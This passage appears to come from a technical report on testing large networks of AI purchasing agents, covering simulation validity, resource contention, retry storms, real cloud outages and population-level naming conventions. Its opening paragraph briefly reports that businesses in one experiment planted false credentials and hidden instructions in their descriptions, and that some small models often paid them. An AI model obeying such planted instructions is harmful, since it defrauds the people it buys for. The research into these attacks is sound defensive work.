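The experiments also show that small models can be misleading stand-ins for stronger ones. Some businesses put false credentials or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never paid them, while two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often did. A population of small models could therefore make fraud look much more profitable than it would be among stronger agents. Qwen3-14B would make fraud look less profitable, because it often stopped without paying anyone. A tester who counted only payments to dishonest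 businesses would rank it among the safest models.

Bansal and colleagues compared the market with calculated baselines, such as always choosing the cheapest suitable business, rather than with a real marketplace. A central server ran the search and carried every message, and the agents did not learn from earlier trades. The results are therefore evidence of how particular models choose, but provide little evidence of how a decentralised network of businesses would develop over months.

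### OASIS and its million users

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated far larger populations on copies of the social networks X and Reddit. A recommendation system shows each agent some posts, and the agent chooses from up to 21 actions, such as reposting, commenting or doing nothing. In the largest experiment, 196 prominent users and one million ordinary ones reacted to four true news stories and four false ones. All the agents ran on Llama-3-8B, a small model, and the experiment took up to a week on 24 processors. On all four topics, more posts were related to the false stories than to the true ones.

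Only around 10,000 of the million agents were active at a time. The simulation had 60 steps, each representing three minutes, and an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of acting in any step. Ordinary agents therefore averaged 0.6 turns over the whole run, and about 55% of them never acted. This may be realistic for social media, where most people only read, but a run of the purchasing network at the same activity rate would leave more than half the suppliers untested. AgentTorch, another platform in Yang and colleagues' comparison, reached 8.4 million agents by querying a model for each type of person instead of for each individual.

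Yang and colleagues compared smaller runs with real data. They recreated 198 cases of posts spreading on X, each involving 100 to 700 users, with an average error of about 30%. The simulated posts reached roughly the right number of people, but through chains of reposts that were too short. In another test, people tended to counter an initial dislike with likes, while agents tended to follow it with more dislikes. The experiment with a million agents had no such comparison, so it shows that the software can run at that size but not that the results are accurate.

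Size did seem to change one result. When posts contained false facts, groups of 10,000 agents tended to follow an initial dislike, but groups of 100 showed no such tendency. The smaller groups wrote about 14 new comments per step and the larger ones 1,393, so a real effect would have been much harder to detect in the smaller groups. By running many groups of 100 and pooling their comments, a tester can check whether size changed the agents' behaviour or only made the effect easier to detect.

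### What simulations leave out

Network researchers met these problems long before language models. In *Why We Don't Know How To Simulate The Internet*, first presented in 1997, Paxson and Floyd argued that the internet is hard to simulate because it is varied and changes quickly. Their 2001 revision describes a testing tool that could distinguish more than 400 implementations and versions of TCP, the protocol that carried most internet traffic. It also reports that the median size of a file transfer at one laboratory fell from 4,500 bytes to 2,100 in five months. The internet's size adds to the difficulty, because events too rare to appear in a small network happen routinely in a large one. *Simulation is Crucial* adds that neither test networks nor the simulators of the time could reach the size of the global internet.

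Simulations of agents usually omit seven things, any of which could reverse a conclusion about the purchasing network:

| Left out | What the simulation shows | What could happen in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven delays | The cheapest suitable supplier wins | Buyers that favour early bids choose the fastest supplier |
| Rate limits | 99% of jobs end within two minutes | A firm's agents need 167,000 tokens a minute to bid, and a cap of 100,000 makes 40% of their bids late or missing |
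| Churn | When a tenth of agents can do a job, 12% of samples of 20 contain no bidder | If 30% of listed agents are offline, 23% contain none |
| Mixed versions | Buyers learn of every completed job | Some buyers wait for a state name that the new version has replaced |
| Strategic owners | More bidders bring lower prices | Owners agree on prices, or enter one supplier under many names |
| Changing models | Suppliers read orders correctly | An update changes how 2,000 agents read orders on the same day |
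| People who intervene | Stuck jobs stay stuck, so the design fails | Staff cancel the jobs and order again |

Human intervention can also make a protocol look too reliable in a small trial. Staff can quietly fix the few stuck jobs, but the same failure rate would overwhelm them in the full network. Floyd and Paxson warn that a large network can't rely on people to keep it stable.

Some of these omissions have changed results. *Internet Research Needs Better Models* shows that a simulated queue fluctuated less sharply when the traffic had a wide range of delays, from 20 to 460 milliseconds. A designer who had given every connection the same delay might have tried to correct a problem that the simulation had exaggerated. When Yang and colleagues made every agent in OASIS active at every step, instead of having agents follow real users' daily habits, the simulation reproduced the spread of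 posts much less well. Owners' strategies are easy to omit because the software may have no way to represent them. According to *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), the agents in OASIS act synchronously and by default can't collude, so studying collusion required adding private channels and shared memory.

A sound result can also become irrelevant when conditions change. Floyd and Paxson describe proposals for router mechanisms that would compensate for a weakness in one version of TCP. Newer versions of TCP would have replaced that one by the time anyone could have installed the mechanisms. A protocol tuned to the way one language model bids could likewise be outdated by the time it is deployed.

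### How single runs misled Tor researchers

Tor is a network of computers run by volunteers, called relays, that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through several relays in turn. *Once is Never Enough* (Jansen, Tracey and Goldberg, 2021) found that researchers proposing improvements to Tor normally drew one small sample of its relays, then ran one simulation of the existing design and one of each alternative.

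To test this practice, Jansen and colleagues chose a question with an obvious answer, whether 20% more traffic would slow downloads. They ran 420 simulations of networks at 1%, 10% and 30% of Tor's real size. At 1%, downloads seemed to get faster under the heavier load, even after 100 runs at each load, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped so much that the opposite could also have been true. At 10%, 100 runs at each load clearly showed a slowdown, and at 30% five runs were enough. In the smallest networks, ten runs at each load also suggested that extra traffic reduced failed downloads, while 100 runs showed that it increased them.

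Jansen and colleagues drew three networks, each with a different sample of Tor relays, and ran each with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events. Results differed far more between networks than between seeds, so repeating one network with a hundred seeds would give a precise answer about that network that could still be wrong about Tor. Jansen and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, each with a newly drawn network if computing time is short, and advise against networks at 1% scale.

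If results from n networks have standard deviation σ, the 95% interval extends t × σ/√(n−1) on either side of the average, where t depends on n and comes from a standard statistical table. This leaves out the smaller error within each network. The margin is 12.7σ with two networks, 1.4σ with five, 0.75σ with ten and 0.2σ with 100, so most of the improvement comes from the first ten networks.

Jansen and colleagues also checked their simulator, which runs Tor's own software over a simulated internet, against the live Tor network. Three full-size runs, with 6,489 relays and 792,000 users, came close to Tor's published performance figures. A full-size run took more than eight days. Designers of the purchasing network could similarly run real A2A libraries over simulated connections, so faults between protocol versions would still appear, but they have no live network of that size to compare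 the results with.

### Forecasts and mechanisms

Critics argue that simulations with language models rarely get even this much checking. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed such studies of human societies and found that many relied only on whether the agents seemed believable. Even the most careful studies did not show that the output was accurate enough for the simulation's purpose. They argue that language models make simulations harder to check because nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer. They also point out that several mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern, so a simulation can show that one mechanism is sufficient to produce it, but not that this mechanism operates in the real world.

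Small changes in wording can also change the outcome. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They described the agent's character in different formats that had the same meaning, such as a paragraph or a table. With 30 runs per format, changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same kind of change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point, so a test on one model is weak evidence of how sensitive another will be.

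Researchers can defend simulation without claiming that it can forecast. Floyd and Paxson continued to recommend it for understanding how a network behaves and for finding surprises, but they distrusted findings such as "protocol A performed 23% better than protocol B" unless the question was narrow and the conditions well defined. Bansal and colleagues similarly argue for simulating whole markets before deployment, because parts that work well separately can interact badly.

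The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different claims in mind. Ye and colleagues would accept modest checks for a simulation that only suggests hypotheses, but ask for stronger ones when it is supposed to explain a mechanism and the strongest when it guides policy. If a simulation of the purchasing network shows early bids driving up prices, that is a good reason to test for the effect, even if nobody knows how often it would occur. But a plausible mechanism can't support a forecast that 99% of jobs will end within two minutes.

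Part of the criticism also applies less here. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that a language model can stand in for a person, but the purchasing network's agents are language models, so a simulation can run the same models and prompts instead of imitating them. The doubt still applies to simulating the owners who set the agents' goals and the staff who intervene. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a review in which most studies found that simulated people vary less than real ones, so simulated owners may not produce the unusual strategies that cause the most trouble.

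### Checking a simulation of the purchasing network

To check the two-minute limit, a tester would first list the simulation's assumptions and note which are measurements and which are guesses. The list would include the time each model takes to write a bid, providers' rate limits, the share of agents offline and the pattern of demand. Even the rate of one job per agent per hour rests on a guess that orders are spread evenly across 24 hours. If firms placed the same number of daily orders within eight working hours, the network would have to handle 30,000 jobs an hour instead of 10,000.

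The simulation should then reproduce a small real run. A hundred real agents trading for a day would produce 2,400 jobs. The tester could use half of the jobs to set the simulation's values and the other half to check its output. The tester should compare the times taken to bid, award and confirm separately, because a bidding stage that is too fast and a confirmation stage that is too slow could cancel out in the total. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their averages can hide errors in this way.

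A trial with a hundred agents still doesn't represent the full network well. A buyer who asks 20 suppliers reaches a fifth of them, compared with 0.2% in the full network, so the same suppliers are asked together far more often. If 1% of jobs are late, a day's trial would have about 24 late jobs, but the count could range from 14 to 34 by chance alone. The trial can therefore expose a bad simulation, but it can't confirm the 99% figure.

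Predicting the results of a larger run before doing it is a harder test of the simulation. Suppose the simulation predicts that 0.4% to 0.8% of jobs will be late with 1,000 agents, and the real figure is 3%. The tester should find the missing cause, correct the simulation and predict another run, perhaps with 3,000 agents, because adjusting the simulation until it matches the run it failed to predict would prove little.

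Tests should also vary the uncertain settings. Testing every combination of seven settings with three values each would take 21,870 runs, at ten runs for each of the 2,187 combinations. Changing one setting at a time takes only 15 combinations and 150 runs, which would cost $60,000 for hour-long runs with full language-model agents. Floyd and Paxson recommend this approach, often with values that differ by factors of ten, but warn that a setting with no effect by itself may matter when another changes. A rate limit, for example, may do nothing until demand triples. Rule-based stand-ins can test many random combinations cheaply, and the full agents can then run only the worst ones. Given what Ye and colleagues found, tests of the full agents should also include reworded and reformatted prompts.

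Each repeat should use a new seed and a newly drawn set of firms, models and suppliers. The tester should count runs, not jobs, because jobs in the same run share a network. Ten runs of 10,000 jobs therefore give ten independent results, not 100,000. If an average of 0.8% of jobs are late and the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 percentage points, ten runs give an interval of 0.57% to 1.03%, so the true late rate could still be above 1%. Forty runs with the same spread would narrow the interval to 0.70% to 0.90%.

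Even that narrower interval would not support the claim, because it describes the average network, and the two-minute limit must hold in every network within the operating range. If results follow a bell curve with this spread, about a quarter of networks would have more than 1% of their jobs late. The tester should therefore report the spread between runs and the worst result alongside the interval.

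## Finding overload and timing failures that appear only at scale

Some failures come from load, contention and timing, and would happen even if every agent made perfect decisions. Rule-based stand-ins for the agents can reproduce most of these failures with few resources, but the test population must be large enough, or the shared servers small enough, for the failures to occur.

### Contention for shared resources

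Suppose one supplier's agents share a stock record that only one of them can update at a time. Each agent spends 19 seconds on its own work and then needs the record for 1 second. It also has to check its copy of the record with every other agent, which takes 0.02 seconds per agent. If N agents all ask for the record at once, they need 19 + N + 0.02N(N−1) seconds to make one update each:

| Agents | Seconds for one update each | Updates per minute | Throughput relative to one agent |
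|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 31 | 19.5 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 69 | 27.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 317 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 20,999 | 2.9 | 0.95 |

Throughput peaks at about 31 agents. A hundred agents achieve no more than ten, and a thousand achieve less than one.

The universal scalability law expresses the same relationship as N/(1+σ(N−1)+κN(N−1)). Here σ measures contention, the share of a lone agent's time spent on the shared record (1 second in 20, or 0.05), and κ measures the overhead of keeping copies consistent (0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001). If κ is zero, throughput levels off at 1/σ, or 20 times that of one agent. If κ is above zero, throughput peaks at √((1−σ)/κ) agents and then falls. Gunther (2008) proves in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* that the formula describes agents that all make requests at once, so agents that make requests at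 different times can achieve higher throughput.

The law applies to whatever agents share, such as a registry or a firm's stock database. Gunther lists online reservation systems and database updates among the tasks slowed by both contention and the work of keeping data consistent. With the coefficients above, one firm's 250 agents would together update stock only 3.3 times as fast as one agent. The law doesn't limit the number of buyers in the purchasing network, because each buyer contacts 20 candidates however many agents exist.

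The throughput lost to keeping agents consistent, κ, is easy to miss in a small test. With ten agents, κ lowers throughput by only 6%, which a tester could mistake for noise. With 100 agents, the formula predicts 6.3 times the throughput of one agent, but 16.8 times if κ is left out. The tester should therefore keep adding agents until throughput levels off or falls before fitting the curve. Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability* allows the load to come from simulated users, so scripts are good enough for this measurement.

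The usual remedies are to split the record, for example by product, or to let a single program make all the updates. Agents should also lock the record as briefly as possible. If each agent locked it for the whole 20 seconds that its language model was running, σ would be 1 and adding agents would not increase throughput.

A similar overload took down OpenAI's services for over four hours in December 2024. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers installed a new monitoring program on every machine in every cluster (a group of servers managed together). Each machine began sending requests to the cluster's control servers, and the work needed to handle each request grew with the size of the cluster. A cluster 100 times as large therefore created 10,000 times as much work. The program had caused no problems in a test cluster, because only clusters above a certain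 size failed. Before the release, the engineers had checked processor and memory use but had not measured the load on the control servers, which would have exposed the fault.

### Twenty coding agents and one lock

AI agents have run into contention too. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, which began with agents of equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to stop two agents claiming the same task. But agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock at all. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

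That one measurement can't show which coefficient limited throughput. If contention was the whole cause, σ was between 0.30 and 0.47, and adding agents could not have raised throughput above about 3.4. If consistency costs were the whole cause, throughput would have peaked at six to eight agents, so removing a dozen would have raised it. A run with seven agents would have distinguished the two explanations. Assuming 20 agents had a throughput of 2.5, seven would have reached about 2.2 with contention alone and about 4 with consistency costs alone.

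Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin attributes this to having no one in charge.

The next design gave agents different roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided whether to continue. Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes several revisions. One version had to wait for its slowest worker. Another sent all work through a single "integrator" for checking and merging, and hundreds of workers queued behind it. In the final version, a root planner divides the project among subplanners, and each worker completes its task on its own copy of the code without contacting other workers.

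Larger runs of this design built a web browser. Over one week, the agents made 10 million tool calls and at peak saved about 1,000 changes an hour. The disk then became the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling the same large program on one machine. Standard programming tools also had locks, which hardly matter to a single user. In a later run, the agents split the program into self-contained parts, and throughput rose severalfold. Testers should therefore repeat the scaling measurement after every fix, since removing one bottleneck can expose another.

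Lin says the final design scales linearly in tokens processed, which measure effort rather than working software. Willison (2026) provides an outside check in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The project's automated tests failed at first, and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, the browser ran and displayed pages legibly, with visible glitches. In a later interview with Willison, Lin put the peak at about 2,000 simultaneous agents. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents on one machine, so the 2,000 probably ran in separate groups.

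Cursor solved its problem with a hierarchy inside one company, which 40 independent firms can't copy. But the purchasing network doesn't need a shared task file, because each job already has one owner, the buyer. Cursor also gained speed by accepting a small, steady rate of errors for other agents to fix later. That works for code, but a buyer can't simply fix a double order after two suppliers have shipped the goods.

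### One slow reply among many

A buyer that waits for every bid is delayed by the slowest bidder. If one reply in 100 is slow, and slow replies occur independently, 63% of requests that wait for 100 replies are slow. In the purchasing network, where buyers ask 20 suppliers, 18% of jobs would be slow. In a trial where each buyer asked five suppliers, only 5% would be slow.

To keep 99% of jobs within the two-minute limit, no more than about one reply in 2,000 could miss it. A hundred agents produce 2,000 replies an hour, so an hour-long trial would contain about one late reply, which would hardly change the average delay. Testers should record every reply time and report the time that only one reply in 2,000 exceeds. Estimating that time well takes tens of thousands of replies.

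The simplest remedy is for buyers to proceed after 18 of the 20 bids. Only about 0.1% of jobs are then slow, because three suppliers would have to be slow at once. But buyers never see the last two bids, so a supplier whose model runs longer before quoting may lose every job. Another common remedy is to send a second copy of a late request to a different server and use whichever answer comes first. For a language model, the second copy may cost as much as the first.

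Neither remedy works well when many replies are slow for the same reason. Each model family is used by a fifth of the purchasing network's agents. If one family's provider slowed down, 79% of jobs would have at least three slow suppliers among their 20, so waiting for only 18 bids would not help. A second copy of a request would also be slow if it went to the same provider. Testers should therefore slow a whole provider at once, as well as individual agents at random.

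Most experience with this problem comes from web services such as search engines, where one query waits for many servers. Agents can have it too, as the Cursor design that waited for its slowest worker shows, but Lin does not report how the delays were distributed. Testers therefore have to measure how often a model's replies are slow.

### Rare faults and unlucky timing

With sampled bidding, the purchasing network sends 9.6 million announcements and bids a day. If one message in a million triggers a fault, such as a parsing error on an unusual character, the fault occurs about ten times a day. Twenty agents that each announce one job an hour to the other 19 would send only 18,240 announcements and bids a day, so the fault would occur about once every 55 days. A tester needs about three million messages for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, which would take the 20 agents 164 days and the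 full network seven and a half hours. Stand-ins can send the messages much faster, but the messages must include the unusual content that triggers the fault.

Timing faults can become common even faster as a network grows, because they need two events to happen close together. Suppose the registry malfunctions whenever two updates arrive within 10 milliseconds of each other. With 20 updates an hour at random times, this happens about once in five weeks. With 10,000 an hour, it happens nearly 280 times an hour. So 500 times as many agents cause 250,000 times as many collisions.

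Language models leave more time for such collisions. If an agent checks a shared record, spends ten seconds deciding and then writes, the gap between check and write is 1,000 times as long as a 10-millisecond one. Even 20 agents would then collide about once an hour, so a small trial has a good chance of finding the fault. tianpan.co's *The Cascade Problem* describes an agent that passed 50 tests and then, with a hundred copies running, created 40,000 duplicate database records. It names no company and gives no evidence, but the mechanism is familiar. Several copies can read the same "next item" before any of them marks it as done.

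A timing fault started the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025. AWS ran three copies of a program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, its database service, so that one could take over if another failed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy confirmed that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, but was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the new list with its old one. The second copy deleted that list as obsolete, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

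The usual remedy is to make the check part of the write, so that the write fails if anything has changed since the check. Cursor's replacement for the lock worked this way, and a supplier's stock system should too. To find these faults, a tester can insert long delays between each check and the action that depends on it, or model the steps in TLA+ and let the checker try every order. Both methods are better than running ordinary traffic for longer.

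### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) distinguishes it from an ordinary overload by throughput that does not recover once the shock has passed.

Retries could make the purchasing network fail this way. The 2,000 agents that use one model family write about 11 bids a second. Suppose their provider can handle 15 a second, in order of arrival, and each agent gives up after 30 seconds and retries, up to three attempts in total.

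If the provider stalls for 10 seconds, 110 requests pile up. When it resumes, it answers every request before the agents give up and clears the queue in about half a minute.

If the provider stalls for 60 seconds, agents send 660 first requests and 330 repeats. The provider then needs 66 seconds to work through the queue, so agents have abandoned each request by the time the provider reaches it, and its work is wasted. Every new bid now takes three tries, so 33 requests a second arrive at a provider that can handle 15, and the queue grows. This flood of repeated requests, which engineers call a retry storm, keeps the provider overloaded after the stall ends, until someone intervenes.

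Twenty agents on the same provider would never reveal this problem, because they would send only about 0.1 requests a second, and even triple that load would leave the provider almost idle. A tester can reveal it with 200 stand-in agents and a server limited to 1.5 requests a second, which gives the same ratio of load to capacity as the full network of 2,000 agents.

The internet had an overload and timing failure in October 1986, when it had about 10,000 users by ESnet's count in *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. Throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the timers that decided when to resend data. The recommended setting worked only up to 30% of network capacity.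 Above that, computers resent data that was delayed but not lost, and the duplicates filled the network and caused further delays.

Jacobson and Karels blamed the protocol's implementations more than the protocol itself, so a sound specification would not have prevented the collapse. Their remedies included estimating how much delays vary, doubling the wait after each failed attempt (exponential backoff), starting new connections slowly, and halving the amount of data in transit when some was lost.

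Backoff alone would not fix the overload in the purchasing network. It spreads retries over a longer period, but new jobs keep arriving, and if each bid still takes three tries, the provider still receives 33 requests a second on average. Jacobson and Karels noted that exponential backoff can't guarantee stability with an unlimited population of users. A retry budget works better here. If retries could add at most 10% to the agents' normal traffic, the provider would receive about 12 requests a second and the queue would shrink. The provider could also discard expired requests and use its capacity for the rest.

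The AWS outage shows the same mechanism in a modern cloud. Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 a.m., after more than two and a half hours. The system that starts new virtual servers then had to renew its lease on every physical machine in the region. There were so many machines that leases timed out before the system could finish renewing them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". With fewer machines, every renewal would have finished in time. AWS engineers had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting servers to empty the queues, and they had restored the leases by 5:28 a.m. AWS is adding a large-scale test of this recovery process and will limit incoming work according to the length of the queue.

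Later that morning, automatic health checks, a safety mechanism, made the problem worse. They failed for new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived, even when the servers were healthy. The checks repeatedly removed servers and put them back, which overloaded the checking system and took more capacity out of service. A registry that removed slow suppliers from its lists could cause a similar loop, because the remaining suppliers would receive more announcements and slow down too. AWS's remedy is to limit how much capacity failed checks can remove.

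Similar failures have occurred elsewhere. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) drew its examples from years of running large systems. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched many organisations' public incident reports for more examples in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. The 2021 paper called protecting against unknown metastable failures an open problem. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services to predict when a particular service is vulnerable.

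A direct test is to run the network at its highest claimed load, stall a shared server for a fixed time, and keep measuring after the stall ends. The important figure is how many jobs finish on time, because the server may look busy while every answer arrives too late. Repeating the test with stalls of 10, 30, 60 and 120 seconds shows how long a stall the network can recover from. The tester should also vary the load, since a network that recovers at half its capacity may not recover at three quarters.

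### Retries by AI agents

The largest of the recent incidents involving AI tools happened at the code-hosting service GitHub on 17 August 2026, when a traffic peak overloaded one of its data centres. According to GitHub's incident summary, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), delayed replies triggered a retry bug in the code editor VS Code. Requests to the service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Most other services recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the token service took until 21:02. Engineers had to block its incoming requests and then readmit them gradually.

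GitHub (2026) reports another such loop on 6 August. The machines that run automated jobs received jobs that GitHub had already revoked, and kept retrying them instead of taking valid ones. In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, GitHub describes both outages as capacity failures at their core and says it is introducing retry budgets.

Agents contributed to the growth in traffic. GitHub named agent-driven programming as the main reason it raised its expansion target from 10 times its capacity to 30 times. But ordinary software did the retrying in both outages, so they are not evidence that language models themselves cause retry storms.

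In a much smaller incident, agents shared a limit without anyone noticing. ncubelabs' *From 429s to Guardrails* describes about two dozen agents at a small firm, many of which used the same account key for Anthropic's models. After the firm switched on regular background check-ins, the agents' combined requests exceeded the key's rate limit. The provider returned error 429 ("too many requests"), and the agents' retries added to the load. So few agents could exceed the limit because many of them shared one key, so testers should list every shared key, account and provider before deciding how large a trial needs to be.

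A service can also return a 429 error by mistake. OpenAI reports that in June 2026 a fault in a system behind its rate limiter caused the limiter to reject requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as though users had exceeded their limits. In the purchasing network, all 2,000 agents on one model family could receive the same false error at once. If they all waited exactly 60 seconds, they would retry at the same moment, so each agent should add a random amount of time to its wait.

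A retry storm can sharply raise an agent's costs if it repeats model calls, but may barely affect them if it repeats other requests. tianpan.co (2026) notes that each new call to the model resends the whole conversation, so with 8,000 tokens of context, one call and three retries use 32,000 tokens. But when the software vendor Latitude found a retry storm in its own agent, the retries were ordinary web requests and used no tokens. An affected turn took 83.6 seconds instead of 8.1, while its cost rose only from 1.57 cents to 1.84. A spending alarm would not have gone off, so testers should measure attempts and delays as well as spending.

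Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. If the network library, the tool and the agent each try three times, one failure can produce 27 calls, as *The Cascade Problem* notes. If each layer instead makes three retries after its first try, the total is 64. The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry.

A language model may also improvise after a failed request by rewording the order, trying another tool or asking a different supplier. A retry counter might not count these as retries, and a reworded order with a new identifier could get past a check for duplicates. Cursor saw something similar when it required every change to be free of errors. Many agents left their own tasks to fix a single small mistake and got in one another's way. Improvised retries could keep a whole network overloaded, but this is still an inference from older systems, in which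 fixed code did the retrying.

A tester can check part of this inference with 100 real agents by making a supplier's server fail for them and counting how many requests they send for each bid, including reworded requests and requests to other suppliers. The provider in the example above can handle 15 requests a second and normally receives 11, so an average of more than about 1.35 requests per bid would sustain the overload.

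## Finding collective behaviour that changes with the number of agents

A network can also go wrong even when every message arrives and every agent works as its builder intended. Suppose the purchasing network's protocol doesn't specify whether a quoted price includes tax. An agent tested alone picks each reading about half the time. After a few weeks of trading, all 10,000 agents might assume that prices exclude tax, although nobody decided this. Ten agents in a trial might have settled on the opposite reading.

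### Agreeing on a word

Researchers study this kind of effect with the naming game. Two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent then learns what the other chose, and another pair plays. The agents have no incentive to bring the whole population into agreement, and their prompts don't mention a population.

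In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the game. In populations of 24, where each agent chose among ten letters and remembered its last five games, all the agents ended up using the same letter. With three of the four models, this took at most 15 rounds, each with as many games as there are agents. Populations of 200 reached agreement about as quickly.

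Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference on their first move. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters and examined the agents' early moves. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. The agents treated both letters alike on their first two moves, but not on the third. For example, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout its history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing an agent's first answer can't reveal this bias, because it appears only once the agent has a history.

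### From 3 agents to 1,000

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) examines how the outcome depends on population size. The agents chose between two words, gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch and remembered their last five games.

Each game has four possible outcomes, so such an agent has only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. Flint and colleagues gave every memory to four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) and stored in tables the probability that each model would choose each word. They calculated these probabilities from the scores that a model assigns to possible next words, which avoids the gaps that sampled answers can leave. Simulations in which agents drew their words from the tables closely matched runs with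 the models themselves.

One of the word pairs was "White" and "African". A single GPT-4o agent with no memory showed no preference between them, but populations increasingly favoured "African" as they grew:

| Agents | Runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

These percentages are shares of runs, not of agents. In runs with ten agents, 72% of the groups settled on "African" and 28% on "White", and almost no disagreement remained within any group.

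Chance has more influence in a small group. If two of three agents happen to match on "White" early on, the third soon follows. In a large population, early chance matches on different words mostly cancel out, so both words stay in use for longer and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories can decide the outcome. A simpler calculation shows how strong this averaging is. If each agent independently had a 55% chance of favouring one word, a majority would favour it in 57.5% of groups of 3, 84% of groups of 101 and 99.9% of groups of 1,001. These figures don't predict the results in the table, because agents in the naming game also influence one another.

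A tester who ran one trial with ten agents would have a 28% chance of seeing them settle on a word that 1,000 agents never choose. Small groups also need many more runs. It takes about 200 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 59.9% from an even split. With 1,000 agents, ten runs would be enough, because all ten would go the same way, which would happen by chance only once in 512 attempts.

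### Reversals and thresholds

Flint and colleagues tested eleven word pairs with each model. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but populations of six or more favoured "gay", so testing one agent or a population of five would have given the wrong prediction for every larger population.

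The population size at which one word always won varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall". For Qwen with "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in populations of up to about 10,000. There is therefore no standard size at which a trial becomes large enough, and even a trial with 1,000 agents could mislead the designers of the purchasing network.

The direction of the bias also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Individual agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences.

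Some populations never agreed. With Llama, agents agreed on "old" or "young" in a smaller share of runs once the population passed a certain size, and the same happened with "less" and "more". If agents in the purchasing network had to agree on a term before they could trade, failing to agree would violate a liveness property, and a small trial would not reveal the problem.

### An equation for very large populations

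When a population is so large that chance hardly matters, it is enough to track the share of agents that have each memory. Physicists call this a mean-field approach, because each agent in effect plays against the average of the whole population. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, Flint and colleagues describe its change over time as:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The term −x_k represents agents that had memory k before their latest game updated it. The sums add up the agents that arrive at memory k. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j), which comes from the stored tables, is the probability that the first agent has memory k afterwards. There is one equation for each of the 1,365 memories, and a computer can solve them together, starting with every agent's memory empty.

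The population stops changing when, for each possible memory, as many agents gain it as lose it. This happens when all the agents have settled on the same word and their memories contain only that word. Such an agreement is stable if a few agents that use the other word soon return to the common one. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the favoured word was stable or both words were. For Llama, neither "less" nor "more" was stable, which explains why its large populations kept using both.

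When both words are stable, the starting point determines which one the population adopts. All the populations in the study began at full size with empty memories, but a live network grows. Suppose ten agents found the purchasing network and settle on the less favoured reading of a price, then others join a few at a time and learn from those already trading. The network could reach 10,000 agents with a convention that 10,000 agents starting together would never have chosen. Testers should therefore simulate the planned growth as well as the final size.

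Researchers can also check simulations against the equation. If simulated populations of 1,000 and 3,000 agents both behave as it predicts, a population of 10,000 probably will too. The equation can't predict what ten agents will do, because it leaves out chance.

### Two words and one model at a time

The study isolates the effect of population size by keeping the rest of the setup simple. The agents chose between only two words, every agent in a population used the same model, and any agent could meet any other. The purchasing network has five model families, and its agents may deal mostly with others in the same trade, so separate groups could settle on different conventions.

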